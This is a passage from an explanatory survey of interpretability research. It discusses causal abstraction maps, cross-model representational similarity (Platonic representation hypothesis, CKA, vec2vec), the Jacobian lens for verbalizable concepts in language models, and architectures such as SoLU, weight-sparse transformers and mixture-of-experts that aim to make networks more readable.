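- At every layer, each possible answer can be reached from some activation. This can fail when a model has far more tokens than coordinates, but language models seem able to produce almost any token in practice.
- The network has enough room. Each variable needs its own coordinate, in an order that fits the algorithm, and every layer needs at least one coordinate to spare.
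- The network gives the right answers to the task.

An algorithm for the sentences about Mary and John might have one variable, whether the giver is the person named first. Because every sentence has its own activation, the map can compute the variable's value from the activation and put it in one coordinate, with the identity of the sentence in the spare coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map has to turn the new combination of coordinates back into an activation. It can be defined to give an activation from which the network produces the answer that the algorithm requires, since there are only countably many combinations to assign. The map computes the variable, and the network contributes little more than a distinct activation for each sentence and a way to produce each answer.

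The experiments suggest that such maps can be learned, even without the fifth premise. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the sentences about names. The two smallest never learned the task, yet a non-linear map could still match them to the algorithm. The largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fit that model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. A linear map scored nearly perfectly only on the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

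In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, the choice of map also affected where the network appeared to store a variable. Linear maps worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

The flexible map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

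### Which read-outs to allow

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in another form. But if they allow any map, the theorem implies that the test can succeed for almost every network, so success reveals nothing about the one they are studying. To claim that a network represents a variable in a readable form, researchers must therefore limit the maps they allow, as they must with probes, though any limit they choose is open to objection.

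Reading variables only from single neurons is the strictest option, but it misses any variable that the network spreads over several neurons. Linear maps allow for such spreading, and the next layer also begins by applying a linear map to its input. But networks are built from non-linear functions, so there is no general reason to expect every variable to be linear. Recurrent networks that store sequences by magnitude are a counterexample. Linearity also doesn't guarantee use, since the ANDs in a random layer are linearly readable and the patch that acts through a dormant pathway changes only one direction.

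A researcher could instead limit the map's complexity. Work on probes offers several ways to do this, such as measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels or reporting accuracy at each level of complexity, but none determines how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. A small non-linear map might recover a variable that the network uses, or the map might itself compute the variable.

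Requiring the map to work on new kinds of input, such as unfamiliar names, rules out simple memorisation without assuming any particular form. But a map that has learned the whole algorithm would also meet this requirement, even if the network doesn't use that algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust linear maps because their scores follow the model's progress during training. They admit they cannot justify this formally, and in some cases the linear map scored higher than the model itself, so the map may also have learned part of the task. They recommend deciding case by case which maps to use. This is reasonable, but it lets researchers choose whichever map supports their explanation. Researchers can reduce that risk by choosing the class of maps before the experiment and fitting the same class to a network with random weights. If the random network scores just as high, the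 trained network's score is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

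## Features shared across networks and with people

A feature that one network demonstrably uses may be absent from other networks, and people may have no concept for it. If separately trained networks learn the same features, a condition called universality, a researcher who has understood a feature in one model can expect to find it in the next. People also need a concept for the feature in order to describe it. Either condition can hold without the other. Every strong chess program might learn a pattern that no player has ever named, and only one network might have a feature for something as familiar as birthdays.

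### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim about universality concerns whole representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, and the hypothesis treats images and sentences as shadows of this kind.

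Huh and colleagues compare two networks by checking whether they place the same inputs close together. For every input, they list the k inputs with the nearest activations in each network, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by k. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a beach photograph are a lake, a harbour and a desert in one network, and a lake, a desert and a swimming pool in the other. Two of the three match, so this photograph scores 0.67. The networks' score is the average over all inputs. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use captioned images, giving the image to the vision model and the caption to the language model.

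Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a broad set of tasks resembled each other more than weaker models did. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. The paper proposes three causes:

- Each additional task rules out some representations, so models that perform many tasks have fewer to choose from.
- Larger models can get closer to the best representation, if there is a single best one.
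- Deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones more strongly, which narrows the choice among representations that fit the data equally well.

These causes are hard to separate, because the larger models have usually also learned from more data and more tasks.

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which they can prove convergence. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and every kind of observation records each event without losing information. A model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. For the best such model, the inner product of the activations for a and b is, up to a constant,

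log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If beaches and boats each appear in 10% of time windows and appear together in 5%, the value is log 5. Images and sentences record the same events, so vision and language models end up with the same inner products. One model's activations are then a rotation of the other's, apart from the constant, and a feature with a direction in one has a direction in the other.

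Real observations lose information. A caption, for example, leaves out most of an image. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges this and reports that more detailed captions raised the agreement between language and vision models. The paper also limits its hypothesis to models that perform many tasks, since a network that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

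Even for vision and language, the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means fewer than two shared neighbours in lists of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 for lists of ten drawn from 1,000 inputs. The models' representations clearly have something in common, but they are far from the same, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Later work has questioned the trend. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, also found that similarity between local neighbourhoods is more robust than similarity measured by comparing all distances at once.

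*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts the similarity but rejects the explanation. It argues that the probability distribution of events in the world is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This is a fair objection to the wording, but in the idealised proof representations do converge to something, a particular set of inner products.

A harder objection is that similarity does not determine what the activations represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose a state occurs when an animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. The correlations don't settle whether the state represents horses and is sometimes wrong, or represents "horse or cow in the dark" and is always right. Likewise, two networks that both merged French with recipes in one feature would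 match perfectly on that feature.

### Translating embeddings without pairs

If two networks arrange texts in the same way, it should be possible to match their activations without knowing which ones come from the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on text embedding models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their method, vec2vec, maps the vectors of both models into a shared space and from there into either model's space. Training uses a separate collection of vectors from each model and rewards translations that are hard to distinguish from the target model's real vectors and that return to their starting point when translated back.

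In one test, they translated vectors into the space of an embedding model called GTR and searched for the right text among 8,192 candidates.

| Method | Average cosine similarity to the correct vector | Correct text ranked first | Average rank of correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| No translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |

Optimal transport, an older technique, matches the two collections of points as a whole. Its cosine similarity is nearly as high as vec2vec's, yet it almost never finds the right text. This is probably because the vectors of one embedding model tend to point in similar directions. If every pair of vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.5, a method that always outputs their average direction scores about 0.71 on every text without identifying any of them.

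The 99% is strong evidence that the two models arrange these texts in similar ways. But the training and test texts came from the same dataset, and both models are designed to place similar texts close together, so the result may not extend to the intermediate layers of networks with different purposes. The result is also about identifying texts rather than features. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same task. An accurate linear translation preserves the information that linear probes can read, but it does not identify either model's feature directions.

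There is less evidence about individual features. Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dravid and colleagues that found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. They also cite stitching experiments, in which researchers feed the early layers of one network into the later layers of another through a small trained map. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can use the other network's activations. Comparing SAE latents between networks seems more direct, but even two SAEs trained on the same network can differ in many of their latents.

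### How similarity scores mislead

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common alternative to counting neighbours. For each network, a researcher subtracts the average activation and makes a table of the inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables.

CKA can be high for networks that have nothing in common. If two networks have unrelated random activations with m independent coordinates of equal variance, their expected CKA on n inputs is about m/(m + n). On 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 coordinates and 0.5 for 1,000. Similarity could therefore appear to grow with model size even if the networks shared no features. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes the critique by Gröger and colleagues as a similar warning that larger models leave more room for spurious correlations. Shuffling one network's inputs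 gives a chance level for comparison. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score depends on k and n but hardly on width, which may be one reason local agreement survives the critique.

Superposition has the opposite effect. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that with many inputs and uncorrelated features of equal variance, CKA depends only on the inner products between each network's feature directions. It equals the cosine similarity between the two tables of these inner products. Consider three networks that each store four features in two coordinates:

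| Network | Features | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | (f₁ − f₂, f₃ − f₄) |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | (f₁ − f₃, f₂ − f₄) |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 5 | (f₁ − f₂, f₃ − f₅) |

Each network's table has a 1 for every feature with itself and two −1s for every pair of opposite features, so the squared entries add up to 8. A and B agree only on the four 1s, so their CKA is 4/8 = 0.5. A and C agree on three 1s and on both entries for the pair of features 1 and 2, so their CKA is 5/8, or about 0.63. CKA is therefore lower for A and B, which have identical features, than for A and C, which share three of four. Linear regression from one network's activations to the other's gives the same two values as average R². Yet if the features are sparse and never negative, a ReLU read-out recovers all of them well from any of these networks.

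In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, compression causes these reversals. If feature directions are random and independent, two networks with the same d features in m coordinates have an expected CKA of about m/(m + d), which is only 0.09 for 10,000 features in 1,000 coordinates. A pair of networks with partly different features can therefore have a higher CKA than a pair with identical features if its features are less tightly packed. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why larger models look more alike, since they may compress their features less.

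Independent random directions are close to a worst case. Networks trained on similar data may arrange their features similarly, for example by giving similar directions to words that often occur together. If they do, their scores would fall less. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

To fix this, they compare recovered features instead of activations. With artificial data, SAEs trained on the true feature values bring the score back to nearly 1, provided the layer is wide enough for sparse recovery. SAEs trained only on activations restore much of the lost score. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) reports that similarity scores in toy models typically rise when latents are compared instead of neurons.

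For the vision models DINO and CLIP, Liu and colleagues found that one model's SAE latents usually predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence than the simulations provide, because they trained the SAEs jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's latents, which favoured this result. There were also twice as many latents as activation coordinates, so the regression had more predictors.

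*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) makes explicit that comparing features across networks also assumes that the variables the networks share are sparse. Without this assumption, the data may not determine a unique set of features to compare.

### Natural abstractions

Different networks could learn the same features without those features being familiar to people. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which suggests why shared features might also be familiar. It starts from the observation that most details of a physical system have little effect far away. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, are enough to predict most of its effect on its surroundings. Wentworth conjectures that most systems have short summaries of this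 kind, that many different kinds of minds and machines learn approximately the same ones, and that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought.

Networks may converge on the same concepts without those being human concepts, because which summaries are useful depends on the task and on what the learner can observe. A language model that predicts line breaks benefits from tracking the number of characters in the current line, which human readers rarely do. People can describe that feature once somebody has found it, so a concept people rarely use is a smaller obstacle than one they can't understand.

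Language models are also a poor test of Wentworth's conjecture because they learn from human writing, which already divides the world into human concepts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a better test because it learned only by playing against itself. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues found that they could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. This supports the conjecture, at least for a game whose rules and goal are the same for people and machines.

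### Teaching people a network's concepts

AlphaZero also plays better than any person, so it may rely on concepts that people lack. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract such concepts and teach them to people. They compared the continuation AlphaZero chose in a position with worse ones, and searched for a sparse direction along which activations from the chosen continuation scored higher.

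They then kept only the directions whose concepts were teachable and new. They counted a concept as teachable if another network that lacked it improved after training on example positions, and as new if activations from AlphaZero's own games accounted for its direction better than activations from human games did.

Four leading grandmasters solved puzzles built from the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The study shows that a concept can be taught through examples, without a name. But it tested only four players, and some of their improvement may come from practice with this kind of puzzle. They may also have learned a simpler rule that gives the same answers as the network's concept.

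### The part a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, study the overlap with human concepts by looking for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. At each layer, they calculate how a tiny change to the activation at one token affects the final-layer activations at that token and all later ones. These effects form a matrix of derivatives, a Jacobian, which they average over positions and 1,000 prompts to get J. If U is the matrix that converts final activations into token scores, each row of UJ is the direction for one token in the vocabulary.

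The averaging is meant to remove effects that depend on a single context. The result, called the Jacobian lens, gives a ranked list of words for any activation. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial language model, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" brings up "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

There are more tokens than coordinates, so the lens directions can span the whole space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the verbalizable part of an activation as the closest sum of a few lens directions, usually at most 25, with nonnegative weights. This part carries meaningful content from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output. Even in those layers, it explains no more than 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions would explain.

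The remaining 90% of what the model represents is not necessarily alien to people. Much of it seems to concern syntax and similar bookkeeping, which linguists can name. The lens also misses concepts that take several tokens to express, and variance is a poor measure of importance.

The researchers test whether the model uses lens directions to produce its answer by swapping two of them. They measure how much of each direction is in the activation, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap gave the intended answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

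They also estimated concept directions from average differences between activations, without using the lens, and split each direction into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part had the intended effect.

| Task | Verbalizable part's share of variance | Lens directions | Verbalizable part | Remainder | Remainder, with lens values held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
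| Name the item the model was thinking of | 6–7% | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a two-step question | 10–15% | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

Success in the first task means the new item is among the model's five most likely answers, while the second requires the new answer to rank first. The first result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The second is more informative, because swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the model's answer from one number to another.

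In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), reviewer Neel Nanda considers another explanation of the two-step results. "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for French things, so that swapping the country also swaps the answer. But in Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept take effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which counts against this explanation. Nanda and two colleagues reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, though the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

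The model can do some tasks without the verbalizable part. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model as it processed a question about a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero in the strongest version of the test, but barely affected tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

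They compare this pattern to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see many parallels but note that the model largely lacks the brain's self-sustaining activity. Whether or not the comparison holds, the experiments show that the model uses some directions that people can name. Because the lens starts from the vocabulary, the experiments cannot show how many of the model's other features match human concepts.

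### Checking descriptions in words

Other methods describe activations in whole sentences. Gurnee and colleagues mention three: inserting an activation into a prompt and having the model itself explain it, training a model to answer questions about activations, and training a natural-language autoencoder to turn an activation into text and rebuild the activation from that text. These methods can express ideas that a list of single tokens cannot, but they take more compute and may produce fluent claims with no basis in the activation. A convincing description is weak evidence in any case, because people find patterns even for random directions.

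The most direct check is to ask about something the researcher already knows. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations, then tested them on activations from models that had learned additional facts or tendencies. The oracles could recover some of this information even when it did not appear in the input text. Its absence from the text is important because an activation almost always determines the whole prompt, so an oracle could work out the prompt and answer sensibly from it without detecting anything the network had computed. Giving another model only the text and asking it the same question would show how much can be guessed from the prompt alone.

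In a different test with a known answer, Gurnee and colleagues added the lens direction for a word such as "lightning" to the activations for the user's message, then asked the model whether it detected an inserted thought. The model named the right concept in most trials, and adding the direction did not make it say the word earlier in its reply.

A natural-language autoencoder can be checked by how accurately it rebuilds the activation. But a description that repeated the prompt could allow an excellent reconstruction without identifying which properties the network had computed. Agreement between methods helps only if their errors are independent. Nanda notes that the Jacobian lens and natural-language autoencoders both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, so he treats their agreement as modest support. He expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses, which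 researchers must test by other means.

These checks are least informative for concepts that people lack, because researchers can plant only facts and words that they can state themselves. For a feature that has no name, a describer may offer the nearest familiar words, and the description could sound right while missing the distinction that the network makes.

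## How training and architecture change what can be read

Two networks can give the same output on every input and still differ in how easily a researcher can read them. For example, one network can compute 3|x| by computing |x| and then multiplying by 3. Another can compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) in separate neurons, multiply each by 3 and add the results. The second network contains the factor 3 twice, so changing one copy to 4 makes its output asymmetric, while the same change in the first network keeps the output symmetric.

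A linear probe would not reveal this difference, because |x| is the sum of the two neurons and so can be read from both networks. The task doesn't favour either arrangement, so training and architecture determine which one a network learns. Weight decay and random starting weights have already turned out to have this kind of effect.

### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that compute a richer function. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture. This picture shows the network's output for every possible input, and each neuron's activations also form a picture.

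Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then randomly altered the networks behind the chosen pictures, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Nobody set a target, but one line of descent produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

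In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while in the trained network it smears the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because one regularity is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent affect each other.

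A rotation could make orderly features look like a patchwork, so the researchers also examined principal components and changed the weights along random directions. The trained network's skull image still broke up, while the evolved network's varied in meaningful ways. The random changes address the rotation concern better because they don't depend on any choice of axes.

The proposed explanation is the order of learning. The Picbreeder skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they resembled a face, and later changes built on that symmetry, whereas gradient descent fitted both halves of the finished picture at once. In an older experiment, Woolley and Stanley gave the same kind of evolutionary algorithm a fixed target picture, and it produced networks with more neurons and connections than the Picbreeder originals. The fixed target may therefore matter more than gradient descent.

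These findings may not apply to language models, which are very different from the networks studied. The detailed comparison covers only three pictures, and people chose the ancestors of the evolved networks, perhaps partly because they liked symmetry and orderly variation. A network that draws one picture also gains nothing during training from using the same neurons for both halves. A language model's training data includes addition in thousands of settings, so reusing one mechanism helps it more. Kumar and colleagues accept that enough data might unify a fractured representation, and propose training on many pictures of skulls to find out.

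Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 for three chickens, two ducks and four geese in all three. The model could have had separate mechanisms for adding stationery and animals, or a single mechanism that received the wrong numbers. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues reply that good answers can hide a fractured representation, as they do in the network trained to draw a skull. They are right, but this means that only evidence from inside the model can settle the question, and that evidence is mixed. They cite work that found a collection of narrow rules in Othello-GPT, such as one that applies only to a single move when two particular squares are occupied. But Llama-3.1-8B seems to use the same mechanism to add months as to add plain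 numbers.

### Neurons that compete

If ordinary training doesn't guarantee a readable network, researchers can change the architecture to favour one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the non-linear function in a transformer's feedforward blocks with one that makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

In a layer with four neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature aligned with one neuron keeps 95% of its length, compared with 25% for a feature spread evenly over four. This difference creates an incentive to align features with neurons during training.

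The Anthropic researchers inspected neurons without knowing which model they came from, and found that significantly more neurons in the model with the new function seemed to match a concept, phrase or category that people understand. Performance dropped little or not at all once they added a normalisation step after the function. But they also found signs that the function makes some features easier to read by hiding others, so a larger share of readable neurons does not necessarily mean a larger share of readable features. According to a passage quoted in *Interpretability Isn't Free*, they suspected that many features not aligned with neurons were still essential to keeping the loss low. The normalisation may help such features survive, since it rescales the layer's output and can enlarge activations that competition between neurons has shrunk.

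### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restricted the weights instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until it reached the target. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many of them. The training also mildly limits activations, leaving about one in four nonzero at each point.

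To measure legibility, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still reach a fixed loss. The search deletes nodes by holding each one at its average activation over the training data. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a block reads or writes one coordinate of the stream. The score is the average number of edges left per task, where an edge is a nonzero weight between two surviving nodes.

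At the same overall loss on Python code, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary one. Part of this gap probably comes from how edges are counted. The search removes nodes, not individual edges, so if ten coordinates feed ten neurons in an ordinary network, all 100 weights between them count as edges, even if most hardly matter.

The circuits themselves are better evidence. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron in the first feedforward block detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. Deleting the circuits' nodes severely harms performance on the tasks, but deleting everything else does not harm it.

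Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, less than a single bracket among ten. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Gao and colleagues found that both this model and ordinary models of similar ability make this mistake. The explanation predicted the result of an experiment that was not used to build it, which meets one of the most demanding levels of claim that Shi and colleagues distinguish.

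These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match frontier models. Some nodes still respond to several things, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. Tracing a circuit without knowing the task also gets harder quickly. The four main components for closing strings have 41 edges to the rest of the network, while the components involved in counting brackets have about 1,500.

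To study ordinary models this way, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing one, with learned maps between their activations at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and mapped that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test. They call these results preliminary, and successful steering doesn't show that the ordinary model computes the answer in the same way as the sparse one.

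*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have individual meanings, far more than in ordinary models. Its comparisons include a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, as well as Pythia-70M. However, one weight can take part in several circuits and contribute differently to each.

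### The same weights on more neurons

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and divided them among more neurons. They replaced each neuron with two, for example, each receiving half of the original's incoming weights and sharing no inputs with the other. This added outgoing weights, so they deleted the smallest weights in the network until the total returned to its original number, then continued training.

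In the simplest test, the network has to detect whether all four inputs are on in any of eight groups. The original eight-neuron network reaches 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two while keeping every group together raises this to 99.4%. Splitting at random raises it to 88.7%, about half the gain.

A random split can help because it removes most collisions between groups while leaving some neurons that can still detect a whole group. The chance that all four inputs of a group end up in the same half of a neuron is 1/8. Two groups keep interfering as before only if all eight of their inputs end up in the same half, which has a chance of 1/128. With only eight original neurons, though, there is about a 34% chance that no neuron keeps a given group together, which may be why the random split does worse here.

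On image classification, random splits did about as well as splits based on estimated features, and both beat the original network. The assignment of features may still matter, because Kong and colleagues had to guess the features by clustering weights, and they think the clusters probably missed the true structure. Where the groups were known, keeping them together was clearly better.

The gain in accuracy is good evidence that shared neurons limited these networks, especially since it was largest in the narrowest ones. The evidence about readability is weaker. Splitting almost automatically lowers one of the paper's measures, the cosine similarity between neurons' weights, because two neurons that share no inputs have perpendicular weight vectors. The experiments also leave out transformers.

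A related method, *DUNE* (2026), tries to make a trained network easier to read without changing its behaviour. It replaces a polysemantic neuron with one unit per concept and divides the neuron's incoming weights among these units so that the parts still add up to the original weights.

### Experts and superposition

Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which a feedforward block consists of many smaller networks called experts and a router selects only a few to run on each token. Features in different experts do not share neurons, so these models might need less superposition.

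Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by giving the toy model of superposition several experts. With 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, the ordinary model stored more features per dimension than any of the mixtures, and this number fell towards one as the same dimensions were split among more experts. The ordinary model also had the lower loss, but the gap narrowed with more experts. Some of the reduction in superposition therefore comes from storing fewer features. Less overlap also doesn't guarantee readable neurons, because perpendicular features can still lie at an angle to the neuron axes.

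Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, fitted sparse probes to the neurons of 12 language models for 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron from the best expert often predicted a concept almost perfectly, while ordinary models usually needed several neurons. OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters per token, beat an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model from the same family. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts at a time.

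But the comparison favours the mixture-of-experts models in two ways. For each concept, the researchers searched every expert in every layer and kept the best, which gives a mixture many more chances of a good score than an ordinary model with one feedforward block per layer. Models with sparser routing tend to have more experts, so the same problem affects the trend with sparsity. The researchers also tested each expert only on the tokens it received. If 90% of those tokens are positive examples, a probe that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.95. Searching equally many random groups of neurons in an ordinary model, on similarly filtered tokens, would show how much of the advantage remains.

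Herbst and colleagues suggest reading whole experts instead of individual neurons. Their automatically generated descriptions suggest that experts do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. But Kumar and colleagues raise the possibility that several experts must each learn the same principle. If so, a mixture of experts could have cleaner neurons but a more fractured representation.

### What a feature count can miss

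Adversarial training also changes how a network stores features, but estimates of the change depend on the measure. In experiments by Bereska and colleagues, the estimated number of features rose in some cases and fell in others. They suggest that networks with spare capacity add features to become robust, while networks with a hard task or little capacity keep fewer. The pattern appears in several kinds of image classifier, from small fully connected networks to ResNet-18.

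Their estimate can fall even when no features are lost. Suppose 100 latents are equally active, and one then grows until it accounts for half of the activity while the other 99 share the rest equally. The estimate falls from 100 to about 20, although all the features are still there and their directions haven't changed. The number of features that a read-out can recover might stay the same.

Another measure, used in toy models, adds up the squared weights, so doubling every weight quadruples it without adding a feature. Measures of effective dimension count the directions in which activations vary substantially, so they cannot exceed the layer's width, even if the layer represents more features than that. A network can also represent fewer features while its neurons become more polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered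 the estimated number of features. Earlier work they cite found that such noise makes neurons polysemantic by causing the network to encode features redundantly.

None of these measures directly tests whether people can understand a network. Bereska and colleagues cite evidence that adversarially trained image models learn features that are easier to interpret, which could be true whether the number of features rises or falls.

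### Larger networks

The clearest measured effect of size comes from the weight-sparse transformers. When Gao and colleagues widened a model without adding nonzero weights, its loss fell and its circuits shrank. Allowing more nonzero weights at the same width also lowered the loss but made the circuits larger. These results come from small models, and the researchers found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

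The evidence from ordinary networks is less direct. Linear probes read positions better from larger versions of DINOv3, and removing a French neuron did less damage in a larger Pythia model. Neither result measures how much of a network a researcher could understand.

Greater width should reduce interference, but larger models usually learn more features too. Kong and colleagues varied width and the number of classes separately in an image classifier. With a fixed number of classes, splitting neurons helped less and less as the network widened. When the number of classes grew with the width, much more of the benefit remained, which suggests that the wider networks still had too few neurons. It is unknown whether language models gain width faster than they gain features.

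The claims about scale are conjectures. Kumar and colleagues suspect that fractured representations persist in large models, especially for subjects with little training data. They also consider the more hopeful possibility that networks merge redundant mechanisms during grokking, when a network suddenly improves on new inputs long after fitting its training data. Bereska and colleagues found that their estimate of the number of features fell sharply during grokking. Merging could explain this drop, but a network that only discarded memorised examples could show it too.

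Gao and colleagues hope that small sparse models and large ordinary ones share basic circuits, in which case studying the small models could guide research on the large ones. They also acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Their circuits for 20 simple Python tasks can't rule out that possibility.
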